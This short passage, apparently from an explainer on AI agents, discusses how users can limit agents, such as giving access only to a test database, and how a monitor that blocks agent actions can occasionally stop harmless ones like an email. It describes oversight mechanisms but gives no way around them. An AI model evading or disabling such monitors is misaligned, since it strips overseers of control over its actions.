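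Users can limit some forces, such as by giving an agent access only to a test database, but many are outside their control. A monitor that blocks actions also adds another component with its own rules, so a user who doesn't know about it may be surprised when a harmless email fails to send, though this will usually do less damage than sending an auditor the wrong file.
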